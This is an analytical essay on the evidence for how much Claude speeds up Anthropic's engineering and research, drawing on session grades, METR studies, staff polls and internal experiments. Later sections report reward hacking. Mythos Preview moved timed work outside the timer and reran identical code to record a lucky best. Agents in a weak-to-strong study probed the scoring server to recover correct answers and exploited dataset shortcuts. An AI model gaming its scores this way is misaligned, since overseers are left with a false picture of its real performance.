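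Anthropic's own numbers may show a similar pattern. In January, the company reported that its engineers were merging 67% more pull requests per day as they took up Claude Code. Lines of code per person had reached about 2.5 times the baseline in the previous quarter, so the average pull request may have grown by about half. This is a rough guess because Anthropic didn't specify which period the 67% compares with. The announcement also came before most of the rise to eight times the baseline.

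## Work sessions and individual jobs

Anthropic grades its own staff's Claude Code sessions to measure how often Claude does what an engineer asked for, which a count of merged lines can't show. On the most open-ended tasks, Anthropic reports, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, which implies a rate of about 26% in November 2025. Over the past year, staff have also corrected, redirected and taken over from Claude less and less often, even on the most complex tasks.

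### How Claude grades a session

In a session, a person types a prompt, Claude works on it, and the person replies with another prompt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 customer sessions, found that a typical session has about four such turns. Claude takes around ten actions per prompt, such as reading a file, editing code or running a command.

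The judge, a copy of Claude, counts a session as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted and needed no corrections. Claude also sorts the sessions into four levels of complexity, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). In the essay, the top level covers problems that nobody has clearly specified and whose solution the engineer can't yet picture. The paper gives earlier figures of the same kind, in which success at the hardest level doubled between August and December 2025 and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

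This standard is strict in that a session presumably fails if the engineer has to correct Claude once, even if the final result is perfect. But it is also lenient, because it doesn't count bugs discovered after the session ends, such as one found a week later in code the engineer accepted.

Success rates depend heavily on how success is defined. In the customer study, a success counts as "verified" only if there is also hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation. Users with at least intermediate expertise in their task reached at least partial success in 91% to 92% of sessions, but verified success in only 28% to 33%. Many of the unverified sessions probably went fine, since a user who only wanted an explanation leaves no commit. Nobody can convert Anthropic's 76% success rate into a verified rate.

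The fall in interventions is also hard to interpret. Only about a third of customers' interruptions are to correct Claude or supply missing technical context. Customers also interrupt because Claude is slow or because they have what they need. But experienced customers interrupt more often than new ones, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so the fall at Anthropic is probably not just due to staff getting used to the tool, though Anthropic counts its own interventions per session, not per turn.

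### What else could raise the success rate

Anthropic warns that changes in workload can cause short-term fluctuations in the success rate. They could in principle also cause a long rise. Suppose the top level contains only two kinds of task, tracking down crashes, where Claude succeeds 90% of the time, and designing new systems, where it succeeds 20% of the time. If crashes go from 10% to 80% of these tasks, the success rate rises from 27% to 76% without Claude getting any better.

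A shift that large seems unlikely, although the mix of customer sessions did change. Anthropic reports that between October 2025 and April 2026, fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while writing and data analysis together doubled to about 20%. But the estimated market value of the average task rose by 27% over the same months, so customers don't seem to have been switching to trivial work. If Anthropic's staff behaved at all similarly, most of the 50-point rise is probably real improvement. Anthropic could check this by giving old and new models the same set of open-ended tasks.

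Staff also choose which tasks to give Claude. If they don't trust it with a problem, they may never open a session, and the failure that would have followed isn't counted. The 76% is therefore a share of the open-ended tasks people tried with Claude, not of all open-ended work at the company.

The model judging the sessions may also rate the work of another copy of itself too highly. Favaro and Clark report a check for judge bias in their test of research judgment but none for the session scores, and they don't name the judge model. A newer judge might be more lenient, or newer agents might describe their results more persuasively. In the customer study, the classifiers agreed with a stronger reference model on most sessions, which is a fairly weak test of accuracy. The study adds that comparing them with people's own labels may not be conclusive either, because long, complicated sessions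 are hard for people to label reliably.

### The crash and the 800 fixes

Favaro and Clark give one example of a task at the top level. A routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text, access to the cluster and little else. Claude went through the running jobs, tested one environment setting at a time and found that a single obscure debugging flag was triggering the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days.

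If those are eight-hour working days, the job went eight to 12 times as fast. The benefit may have been larger, since training jobs were failing in the meantime. The method was open-ended, but the engineer knew the goal and could easily tell whether Claude had reached it, because the jobs either crashed or ran. Success on tasks like this is therefore weak evidence that Claude can choose what to work on, which is where Favaro and Clark see the large remaining gap.

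The second job was a cleanup in April 2026, when Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand. An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that a person would have needed four years. At about 230 working days a year, that is 920 days, or a little over one day per fix. This pace is believable for bugs in other people's code, which Favaro and Clark describe as slow and painstaking to solve.

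Favaro and Clark present the cleanup as work that wouldn't have happened without Claude, so the benefit to Anthropic was fewer errors rather than four saved years of an engineer's time. They don't say how common the errors were to begin with, or how long the engineer spent supervising.

Anthropic chose both examples and describes no comparable job that went badly, although one employee it quotes mentions days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why." The examples show that Claude can do work like this, but not how often it does.

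### METR's study of transcripts

In February 2026 METR tried to estimate time savings across a whole month of ordinary work. It took 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January, and calculated for each person and day:

$$\text{time savings factor} = \frac{\text{estimated time without AI}}{\text{estimated time with AI}}$$

To measure the time with AI, METR counted the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if several sessions were running. To estimate the time without AI, METR used two OpenAI models. GPT-4o summarized what Claude had done, and GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the context would need to produce the same successful output. METR told GPT-5 to allow no time for failed work, abandoned work or setting up agents.

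The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 human ones. GPT-5's were typically within a factor of two or three of the human estimates, and more than half were too high. That is accurate enough to distinguish a tenfold saving from none, but not a threefold saving from a fivefold one.

GPT-5 graded too generously even though the work wasn't its own. It tended to assume that a task had succeeded if the user quit without complaining. It also looked at each transcript separately, so it missed cases where a later session undid the progress. A Claude judge that sees one session at a time could easily make the same mistakes, even if it didn't favor its own output.

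METR treats the factor as a "soft upper bound" on the real gain in productivity, for reasons that go beyond the judge's errors:

- People use AI for work they would otherwise skip. One staff member would not have done 3.5 of eight sampled pull requests without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time. An Anthropic survey that METR cites put the share of such work at 27%.
- Staff specialize, so they would have done their own tasks faster than the generic experienced engineer GPT-5 had in mind.
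- Nobody spends the whole day in Claude Code. Four hours of coding at four times the normal speed plus four hours of meetings gives 20 hours' worth of output in eight, a factor of 2.5.

The bound is soft because someone might gain even more from AI-assisted work that isn't in the transcripts, such as long chats about a research problem. METR doubts this was true of its own staff.

The person with the highest factor had at least 2.3 main agents running at once on an average active day, while the others averaged between about 1 and 1.5. Running agents in parallel may explain much of the big savings, though the extra tasks may be less valuable. Epoch AI made a similar estimate from the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also treats the result as an upper bound, because it argues that engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

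METR's objections apply directly to Anthropic's four-year estimate, and less directly to the two to three days for the crash. Someone had to fix the crash either way, so the company would really have spent the time it saved.

### Code quality and automated review

Favaro and Clark say that good code has to work and that other engineers have to be able to understand it and build on it. They consider the evidence on the first point clear, based on the session data, but have only staff opinion on the second. Many at Anthropic believe that Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and had roughly caught up by May 2026. There is no full consensus, and Favaro and Clark don't say how many people hold each view. They expect Claude's code to be better than human code within the year. A blind comparison, like the one METR ran with open-source maintainers, would be better evidence than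 staff opinion.

Claude now also checks code before Anthropic merges it. When someone proposes a change, several agents look for bugs in parallel, try to filter out false alarms and rank the rest by severity. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. The share of pull requests that got substantive comments rose from 16% before Anthropic introduced the system to 54% by March. In one case, the system flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a service's login checks, and the engineer said they would have missed it.

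Anthropic ran the reviewer over past code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat website. Catching a third is useful because engineers whom Anthropic ranks among the best in the world wrote that code, and the bugs had got past whatever checks existed at the time.

However, the test covers only changes known to have gone wrong, so it can't show how often the reviewer flags good code. This matters because a reviewer that flagged everything would catch every bug but be useless. Anthropic's March figures partly address this, since engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. But engineers may ignore a bad comment rather than mark it as incorrect, and a correct comment may still not be worth the time. The result also rests on the assumption that people would have acted on the warnings, and the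 test doesn't compare Claude with a second human reviewer, who might have caught some of the same bugs.

A bug from the spring of 2026 shows another weakness of such tests. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a change on March 26 was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once after a session had been idle for an hour, but it cleared the reasoning on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it was doing so. The change had passed several human and automated reviews as well as the company's tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic later reran the reviewer on the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. People know in hindsight which repositories matter, but a live reviewer may not have them, and Anthropic began adding support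 for more repositories only afterwards. Unless the claude.ai test gave the reviewer only what it would have had at the time, the one-third figure may be too high for the model Anthropic used, although newer models would probably do better.

### Human review as the new bottleneck

If engineers merge eight times as much code and people read no faster than before, reviewers have to spend eight times as long on it, read less carefully or let changes pile up. Anthropic was calling code review a bottleneck in March, and its customers reported that many changes were skimmed rather than read closely. By June, Favaro and Clark treated this as a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how fast the whole can go. Suppose a change takes four days to write and one to review. Writing it eight times as fast cuts the total from five days to one and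 a half, which makes the whole job about 3.3 times as fast. Even instant writing would only make it five times as fast. Favaro and Clark see the same problem outside engineering, where staff now produce more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

Anthropic has responded by having people review less. In March, a person still had to approve every change. In October, the team that builds Claude Code was aiming to minimize human review time without increasing reverts (changes that someone has to undo) or incidents, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026). *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that a classifier now rates the risk of each change and sets how many people must review it, which can be none. On November 24, *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reported that Anthropic had launched a set of review agents for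 customers with the same problem.

The team's results so far are good. paddo reports that between June and September the team began merging over twice as many changes, while the proportion it later reverted fell by more than 40%. Reverts are better evidence than a model's verdict on a session, because they depend on what happened to the code afterwards. But twice as many changes at 60% of the old revert rate still means about 20% more reverts in total. Someone also has to notice a bug before the team can revert the change that caused it, and that can take a while, as it did with the forgetfulness bug.

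The blogger paddo objects that every automated reviewer in this process is Claude, so they may all miss the same things. In paddo's own logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. These logs come from one developer, and a second review by Claude might also have found some of the bugs. The objection still matters for Anthropic's evidence because Claude writes most of the code, reviews it and judges whether the session succeeded, so a mistake that Claude tends to miss could get through all three steps.

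Human review is the obvious check on that, but people may be getting less able to do it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody on the team has a complete mental picture of the codebase. A reviewer who doesn't know the surrounding code needs longer to judge a change, or has to trust more of Claude's explanation.

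## Staff estimates of their own speed-up

Records of code and sessions show what Anthropic's staff do with Claude but not what they would have done without it, so Anthropic has also asked them to estimate the difference. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was "somewhat lower". It still finds the claim plausible and concludes that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster with AI.

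### What the March poll asked

The *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026), the safety report Anthropic issued with that model in April, describes the method in section 2.3.5. Anthropic informally polled staff on Slack, its workplace chat, about how much they had produced in the past week compared with what they would have produced without any model. Staff could give a quick estimate, choosing from eight answers: 1, 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3, 5, 10 and at least 20 times as much.

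The question covered only core team projects that people would have worked on with or without AI. In principle, this excludes the extra dashboards and cleanup jobs that inflate line counts. But this works only if respondents kept the restriction in mind, and Anthropic says in a footnote that many may not have thought carefully about such subtleties.

METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they do now and ask how long those would take without AI. That can greatly overstate how much AI speeds up their work. In an example based on one from METR, a researcher spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without it. Doing the whole week's work without AI would take 36 + 4 × 30 = 156 hours, so the researcher could honestly report a 3.9-fold gain. But the researcher would never have spent three weeks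 building the website without AI, and the other 36 hours of work went no faster.

The reported median of four is odd, because "four times" wasn't one of the answers. With 130 respondents, the median lies halfway between the 65th and 66th answers in order of size, so it can be four only if one was three and the other five. The system card gives about four as the geometric mean. Favaro and Clark may have mistakenly called this the median, in which case the true median was probably three or five.

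The respondents were volunteers, and the poll told people to skip it if they hadn't made meaningful use of Mythos Preview. Both factors would tend to raise the result. For example, if as many researchers skipped the poll as answered it, and older models had doubled the output of those who skipped it, the geometric mean for everyone would be about 2.8 instead of four.

Anthropic considers the poll somewhat useful for tracking change over time but is very unsure about the number itself. It doesn't expect quick answers to such a question to be reliable, partly because an employee with a weaker model would often have done a different kind of work.

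### Earlier and later surveys

Staff estimates have risen steeply since Anthropic began collecting them. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, who said they used Claude in 60% of their work and got about 50% more done, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, had people choose from ranges, such as 20–40% more work in the same time.

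The surveys in the system cards for the next models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, were smaller; METR notes that each had fewer than 20 respondents. Anthropic reported that estimates for Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700% more output, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. In informal polls in October 2026, staff estimated an average speed-up of about twelve times.

| Survey | Who answered | Estimated output compared with no AI |
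|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | about 1.5 times |
| February 2026, Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | median 2 times, mean 2.5 times |
| March 2026, Mythos Preview | 130 volunteers from research teams | about 4 times |
| October 2026 | informal polls | average about 12 times |

The rise in the estimates is believable, since the models improved a lot over these 14 months. The size of each step is much less certain, because the samples and the questions changed along with the models. The doubling between February and March compares 16 people with a much larger group of volunteers. The March poll also included answer options as high as 20 times, which can suggest that very large gains are normal. The October figure is an average, so a few very high answers may have pulled it up.

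In a separate survey, Anthropic asked 18 staff to compare Mythos Preview with an employee at its lowest technical grade. Only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four more gave it at least an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. About 13 said it could manage a day-long task with some ambiguity, but about two said it understood the organization's priorities as well as a newcomer would.

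These answers are consistent with a large gain in output, because a researcher who already knows what to do can get a lot out of a model that needs guidance, even if that model might be a poor replacement for the researcher. But this survey was also quick. Anthropic asked people for ten minutes and suspects that discussing what the questions meant would have made the more favorable answers less favorable, as happened with an earlier model.

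### Amodei's much lower estimate

In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15% to 20%, which sounds hard to reconcile with the evidence above. He thought the speed-up had been about 5% six months earlier. The interview was released about a week after Opus 4.6.

Amodei was speaking before the March poll, so the closest staff estimate is the median of two times for Opus 4.6. More importantly, staff estimated how much more each of them produced, while Amodei was apparently estimating how much faster the whole company's work was moving. The company's pace also depends on waiting for experiments to finish, how many chips are free and how quickly people can agree on what to do next. For example, if people's own work takes up 30% of the time needed to improve a model and running experiments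 takes up the other 70%, AI that halves the time people need would cut the total by 15% and raise the pace by about 18%.

Anthropic makes the same distinction when it assesses risk. One of its thresholds for dangerous capability is AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic writes that reaching this threshold would take "far more than a doubling" of staff or of each person's productivity. It gives two reasons: testing promising ideas at scale takes computing power, and each additional unit of research effort may yield less than the one before. As Kwa points out in the July note for METR (2026), researchers could therefore be producing more than twice as much while overall progress speeds up by well under a factor of two.

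### What a true fourfold gain would imply

Anthropic first reported the fourfold figure in April, with few details. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the author objected that nobody outside could tell what it meant and set out several quantities that people might call "productivity uplift":

- Serial labor acceleration. The company would be equally well off if everyone worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, but had no AI.
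- Parallel labor acceleration. The company would be equally well off with four times as many people of similar skill and knowledge, again with no AI. This is worth much less, because people have to coordinate and some work can't be divided.
- Current work acceleration. Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This can be high even if much of that work wasn't worth doing by hand.

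Redwood's argument is about the serial version. Its rough model assumes that staff get faster while the supply of chips stays the same. In that model, a true fourfold serial gain would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, close to the doubling that Anthropic treats as a "dramatic acceleration". If the gain were real, Redwood would have expected AI to automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four, mostly because models would already have to be much more capable than they seemed.

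The author thought this very unlikely and put the serial gain at about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. The author acknowledges that these are guesses, but they agree surprisingly well with Amodei's estimate. If his 15–20% refers to the overall pace of AI progress, the same model implies that AI helped about as much as having everyone work 1.45 to 1.6 times as fast. Redwood also believed that well-informed Anthropic employees who had thought about the question would put the serial gain closer to 1.5 times than to four.

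The 130 respondents could still be right. The poll asked about output on core projects, which doesn't correspond exactly to any of Redwood's definitions, and someone who gets four times as much done on a project may still spend half the week in meetings. But unless Redwood's model is badly wrong, the argument rules out the most dramatic reading of the figure.

The Opus 4.7 system card soon supplied much of what Redwood Research had asked for, including the wording of the question and the admission that the answers were quick reactions. A larger disagreement remained over how much productivity would have to rise to double the pace of progress. Anthropic had estimated about 40-fold, roughly ten times the gain it observed. Redwood calculated that a serial gain of about 5.3 times would be enough, and understood that another public model, from the AI Futures Project, would require about eight.

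The choice matters more after the October polls. If a twelvefold gain were real in the serial sense, AI would already have more than doubled the pace of progress on Redwood's figures, but would still be far from doing so on Anthropic's. Polling more people can't settle this, because the disagreement is about how much research speeds up when researchers work faster.

### METR's criticism and its 2025 trial

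Anthropic has also used staff surveys to assess risk. Its February 2026 risk report argued that the danger of Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, because the model couldn't easily do an entry-level researcher's job. Most of the company's tests of autonomy had become too easy, so this judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

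METR reviewed that part of the report in May, with access to some unpublished material, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. In the summary of its original review, METR criticized the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative, in a sample of 16 where each response makes up 6% of the total. METR added that the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could replace a researcher. It still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

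The March poll has a larger sample and a better-worded question. Its answers are still coarse, with nothing between five and ten, and the larger sample doesn't correct for who chose to answer.

METR also pointed to its own evidence that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In early 2025 it ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly assigning whether they could use AI on each task. Afterwards the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about as much. In its later paper, METR says it knows of no other study that compared a survey with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure.

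The slowdown occurred with the tools of early 2025, and there is no reason to think that Claude slows down Anthropic's researchers today. But people may still overestimate how much AI speeds them up. The developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, and if Anthropic's staff did the same in March 2026, their true speed-up was about 2.7 times. This figure is only an illustration, because people may judge a large speed-up more or less accurately than a small one.

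### What METR has found since

The obvious way to find out is to repeat the trial, and METR ran another in late 2025. But these experiments have become harder to run and to interpret. Developers have to do some tasks without AI, and as models improve, this takes relatively more effort, which the researchers have to pay for. Developers also choose different tasks now that some take little effort with AI. A trial limited to tasks that people would be willing to do by hand may miss the largest gains, but one that includes everything they now do with AI counts work they would otherwise have skipped.

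Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and it published the results in May. The survey distinguished speed from value. Speed is how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI. To assess value, METR asked how many months people would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

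The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. One wording of the question produced median estimates of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027.

The threefold gain in speed, reported mostly by people outside the leading AI companies and without access to Mythos Preview, makes Anthropic's fourfold figure look less exceptional. If the ratio between gains in speed and value were the same at Anthropic, a fourfold gain in speed would mean 1.9 to 2.7 times as much value. Those figures could be too low, because the March poll had already asked people to leave out work they would only do with AI.

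Nobody checked the survey answers against what people actually produced. The estimate for March 2025 roughly matches what the developers in METR's trial mistakenly believed about their own speed at the time. The sample also wasn't representative, as only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

METR examined seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating. A third seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR thought this had increased the quantity of work more than its value.

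METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. Its researchers lean slightly toward thinking that their colleagues corrected their estimates because they know about the 2025 trial, but they may have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value rather than speed, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains more objectively than the people doing the work.

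## Experiments with a goal set by people

In staff surveys, people have to guess how their work would have gone without AI. An experiment can avoid this guesswork by giving Claude and a person the same task and scoring them the same way. "When AI builds itself" reports two such experiments, one on speeding up training code and one on an open problem in AI safety. They are Anthropic's main evidence that Claude can match or beat skilled people once somebody has set the goal.

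### Making training code run faster

Each time Anthropic releases a Claude model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Its score is the original running time divided by the new one.

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

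Anthropic warns that these multiples depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that they are not real-world training speed-ups. Suppose the fastest possible version of a program takes one minute. Someone who starts from a careless 52-minute version can make it 52 times as fast, but someone who starts from a careful two-minute version can only double its speed. Experts have presumably already done a lot of work on the code that trains frontier models, so it's probably closer to the careful version. Anthropic therefore gives more weight to comparisons in which different models, or a model and a person, start from the same code.

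Mythos Preview's score is 13 times the person's, but this is hard to interpret because scores don't rise in proportion to effort. In a related test, models speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip. Anthropic treats a score of 4 on that test as equivalent to one hour of human work, 200 as equivalent to eight hours and 300 as equivalent to 40. A person's result after a few hours is therefore a poor guide to what they would achieve in a week. For the training code, Anthropic gives no human result beyond eight hours. The essay calls Claude "superhuman" at this work, but the data show only that it does far better than a person does in a working day. The kernel test is better evidence for the claim, since Mythos Preview scored 399 there, above the level for a full working week.

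In June 2026, while testing Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that affected all earlier results for the training code. The running time depends partly on the computer's processor, and the test had not controlled which of several types it ran on. Anthropic reran the test on a single processor type, with about 30 attempts per model.

| Model | Score Anthropic lists from before the fix | Score after the fix |
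|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.99 | 3.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53 | 16.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.09 | 30.75 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.42 | 60.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.77 | 50.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | none | 32.64 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | none | 69.61 |

The corrected scores rise about 15-fold from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview, compared with 17-fold in the essay, so the upward trend remains. Individual scores are less reliable. The re-run changed several by more than 40%, and Anthropic now lists Mythos Preview's earlier score as 42.42, although it printed 51.91 in April.

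Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7 because it typically stopped after one round of follow-up improvements and judged the result good enough. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best. So even when people set the goal, the score depends partly on when the model stops.

Anthropic no longer relies on tests like this to decide how risky a model is. Mythos 5 exceeds the top human thresholds on all but one of them, yet Anthropic judges that it is not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. In July, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Opus 5, which it rates as comparable to Mythos 5 in AI research ability.

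Anthropic also has to check that a fast time is real. In the training-code test, Mythos Preview found a function that ran outside the timed part of the program and moved the computation there, so the timed part only had to look up the answer. Anthropic threw out invalid attempts and had people check the best scores. In another case, after working on an employee's request to make some code faster, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although the typical time was about 7.58. The training-code test counts the fastest time in each attempt, so repeated runs could raise scores there a little too.

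### Can a weaker model train a stronger one?

The other experiment gave Claude more freedom. It concerned how people could train AI systems whose answers they can't reliably judge, a problem they may face if those systems come to know more than they do. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied a small version of this problem using two language models. A weak model stands in for the human supervisor and labels the training examples, making many mistakes. A stronger model then trains on those labels. Ideally, it learns the intended task without copying the mistakes.

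The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The teacher was an open model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the student had four billion. Both are tiny by current standards, so each round of training took less than two hours.

Two reference points define the score. The floor is how well the weak teacher does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong student does after training on correct answers. The share of the gap recovered is:

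$$\frac{\text{student's result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the examples right and the ceiling is 80%. A student trained on the teacher's labels has recovered 23% of the 20-point gap if it gets 64.6% right, and 97% if it gets 79.4% right.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best version recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% within five days. The agents worked for about 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 worth of computing and model access.

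The comparison favors the agents in some ways. The researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents started from those methods and could invent new ones. The agents also worked about seven times as many hours as two people would in seven eight-hour days. The two sides are closer in cost. The Decoder reports that METR assumes $150 an hour for people doing similar work, and at that rate $18,000 pays for 120 hours, about as much as the two researchers would have worked. A longer human effort with new ideas might well have beaten 23%, but it would have needed a much higher score to match the agents.

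### How the agents worked

Each agent had an isolated workspace with tools for training and running models. It could post findings to a forum that all nine agents read, and upload its code for the others to use. Wen and colleagues kept the correct answers on a separate server. An agent could send predictions to the server any number of times, and each time the server returned the share of the gap recovered.

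In one of the simpler ideas, the agent first trained the student for two passes on only the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident. It then trained the student on all the examples for three more passes, changing the parameters half as much at each step. The student learned the more reliable pattern first, so the doubtful labels could then adjust it only a little. This recovered 68% of the gap, almost three times as much as the researchers' best method. A more elaborate idea recovered 93% by checking the teacher's labels against patterns in the student's internal activity and combining 16 separately trained copies. Many directions succeeded that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail.

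Besides the problem and the score, people gave each agent a different and deliberately vague direction, such as using tools that look inside a model or giving some training examples more weight. A second team of nine agents got no such directions, and its members soon settled on a few similar ideas. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), that team recovered almost three times as much as the researchers had, or a little under 70%. Only one team worked under each condition, so part of the difference from the directed team's 97% could be chance, but the vague directions seem to have helped a lot. Favaro and Clark call direction-setting the only meaningful role that people played in the project.

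More detailed guidance made the agents' results worse. In development runs, agents did worse with a fixed sequence of steps than with none, because following the sequence meant starting full training before they had checked whether an idea's basic assumption was true. Without a fixed sequence, they ran small experiments first. Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, which made the results much worse. Many of the ideas sounded principled but didn't work.

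The agents therefore seem to have succeeded more by trying many ideas and quickly dropping the bad ones than by knowing which were good. That strategy needs a score that comes back quickly and takes few resources to produce, and this problem was chosen because it provides one. Anthropic calls the problem unusually well suited to automation and says the result is "certainly not a sign" that its models are general-purpose alignment scientists.

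### How the agents gamed the score

Wen and colleagues had tried to remove shortcuts from their data, but the agents found others that none of the researchers had predicted. On a set of math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer every time. On a coding task, where the student had to predict whether a program was correct, an agent ran the programs against tests and read off the results. Another shortcut was to group the programs by the AI model that wrote them and see which groups were more often correct.

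The agents also used the scoring server to find correct answers. An agent could submit its predictions, change its answer to one example and submit them again. If the score went up, the new answer was right. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. Limiting the number of submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was as low as around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

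Anthropic says it detected the hacks and disqualified those entries. A milder form of gaming is harder to separate from honest work. Training involves some randomness, so an agent could train the same model many times, keep the version that happened to score best and build the next one on it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that because agents could check their scores without limit, the test data had in effect become practice data. Some of the 97% may therefore come from fitting these particular examples well.

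Results on other data are better evidence. The researchers tested two of the agents' best methods on math and coding tasks, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The top method recovered 94% of the gap on math and 47% on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best method recovered 75% on math but made coding results worse. It relied on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much weaker for code.

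Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems it uses to train its products. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's announcement describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues call it one of the top performers and list it at 78%. The 97% method may therefore never have been tested at this scale. The researchers suspect they drew out the larger model's own opinions too crudely, by asking only for an A or a B.

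A later project got further by letting agents work on a large model directly. Claude Sonnet 5 looked for ways to fix unsafe behavior in an early version of Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours it had closed 65% of what Anthropic calls the model's safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version. The winning solution used just over 2,000 training examples, which Anthropic describes as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. So the failure with Sonnet 4 did not mean that automated research cannot work on large models. But the agents again refined more than they invented, mostly taking methods already popular in the research literature and improving them over many rounds. In one area, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), 98% of the proposals used the same published technique.

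### A public contest with a human record

Anthropic designed and scored these experiments itself. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that closely resembles Anthropic's training-code test and has a long record of what people achieved. Contestants try to train a small language model to predict web text to a set standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. METR (2026) analyzed the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, the contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

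A METR researcher, with help from Claude Code, graded how original the idea behind each record was. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as changing a setting or adapting a known technique, produced a speed-up of about 21 times. Successive speed-ups multiply, so deep ideas and breakthroughs account for only the remaining factor of about 1.5. These figures support Favaro and Clark's premise that most progress in AI is incremental.

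But the contest probably undervalues deep ideas. Many shallow steps relied on someone else's hard work. One contestant gained 30% mostly by switching to a sophisticated new software library. Deep ideas may also be more useful outside the contest. METR's example of a breakthrough is Muon, a way of updating a model's parameters during training. Contestants invented it for the speedrun, and developers later used it in much larger models such as Kimi K2. Many of the small tricks may not help in models that large.

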